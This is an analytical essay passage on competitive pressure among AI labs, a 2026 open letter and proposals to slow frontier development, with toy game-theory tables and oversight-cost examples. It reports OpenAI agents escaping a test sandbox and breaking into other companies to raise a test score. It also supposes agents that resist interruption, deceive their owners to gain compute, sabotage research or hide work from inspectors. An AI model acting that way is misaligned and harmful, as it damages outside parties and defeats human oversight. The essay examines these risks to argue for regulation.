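On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives.

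The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signatories, who work inside the companies, write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). This is very close to what Dafoe's theory predicts.

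In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios mentions, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. With invented numbers, one company's results might look like this.

| This company | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

Both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Suppose the government imposes a fine of 2 on any company that races. If it always catches the racers, racing is worth 2 or −1, and slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. If it sometimes misses them, the fine works only when the chance of being caught is more than one half. A rule against racing is therefore of little use without inspectors, and it doesn't affect companies in countries without such a rule.

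The game also changes if companies come to fear the technology itself. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because the winner might lose control of what it has built. A company would then rather slow down as long as its rival does too, so it needs only good evidence that the rival has slowed, not the threat of a fine. An incident like OpenAI's could persuade executives that they are in this second game.

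Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, seems to have reached that view by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embed evaluators in companies, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace development as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

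The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) lists three objections to the employees' letter: China would not wait, the companies could simply stop, and large companies may want rules that keep out smaller ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly objects to letting Amodei lead the effort, since his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes companies' incentives.

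Karpf's point about regulation fits Dafoe's theory, because competition selects whatever gives an advantage, and within a country the law has a large influence on what does. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a similar idea. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This could work for inexpensive practices that recruits and customers can see, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

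Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust rules, which stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, might even prevent a coordinated pause. But politicians can change such rules, and some want companies to coordinate or face mandatory rules. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. In Congress, Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and asked for mandatory rules.

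A slowdown could succeed without refuting Dafoe. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, and supports export controls that help preserve it. A lead of a year or two would work like the sea around Japan, letting a country move slowly until its rivals caught up. The evidence against Dafoe would be much stronger if companies or countries accepted a limit that took away their advantage and kept to it for years. The missile treaty came closer to this, since each side gave up defences it could have built.

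Failure would be just as easy to misread. If the companies kept racing after their leaders had asked for limits, that might show that competition had overpowered them, or that the leaders had never meant it. To tell which, an observer could look at how the companies acted when a binding rule was achievable. A company that felt trapped should support a rule that bound its rivals equally, even an expensive one, and let inspectors in. A company that only wanted to look responsible would be more likely to praise the principle and lobby against the details. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators before its rivals had to is some evidence of sincerity, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than training a model more slowly.

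### Competition among owners of goal-directed machines

Competition and misaligned AI could each be a danger without the other, though in practice each would probably make the other worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts Kulveit and colleagues' account with the case of a single AI system that has no competitors and the right goal, human welfare. It could still be rational for such a system to leave people with formal authority but no real influence.

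Competition affects which agents companies build and how closely they watch those agents. Suppose it costs a retailer £300,000 a year to have people check its purchasing agent. Without the checks, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the agent will cause a loss of £10 million, an average loss of £200,000 a year. The retailer saves money by dropping the checks, and a rival that keeps them has to charge more. If a thousand companies make the same calculation, about twenty will have a serious incident every year. If part of the damage falls on strangers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, even fewer companies will pay for the checks.

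Companies also have a reason to give agents goals that make instrumental convergence likely. An agent told to earn as much as possible over a year may earn more than one that stops after each job and waits. An agent that treats interruptions as obstacles may even look like the better product until something goes wrong. If companies keep buying the agents that finish the most work, they could end up with ones that resist control even though nobody wanted that.

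Goal-directed agents could in turn intensify competition. Winner described how the armed forces of two countries could each justify new weapons by pointing to what the other was building. An agent that wanted more computing power could similarly justify it to an AI company by exaggerating a rival's lead. The company's managers would be inclined to believe the agent because they already feared that rival. Agents owned by different companies might also expose each other's deceptions, but only if their owners cared more about honest reports than about getting ahead.

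Gradual disempowerment would make a misaligned agent harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe officials who can refuse an order and workers whose employers need them. These same people might notice that an agent had gone wrong and switch it off. A society that had replaced most of them could do well for years while its AI systems obeyed, but be unable to respond when one stopped obeying.

A slower race would help with both dangers. Companies would have more time to test their models, and governments more time to decide which jobs should stay with people. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) adds that slowing down would delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. The paper's preferred rule is a limit on total risk, enforced by independent auditors, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe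 per month. That is a very loose limit, since a company just under it would run a risk of about 11 per cent in a year.

Any such rule depends on inspectors who can find out how a company is using its AI systems. The missile treaty was easier to check and needed no inspectors, because satellites could photograph radar stations and missile silos. Unlike a silo, an agent that expected a speed limit to reduce its computing power would have a reason to hide its work from inspectors, even if the company that owned it wanted to comply.
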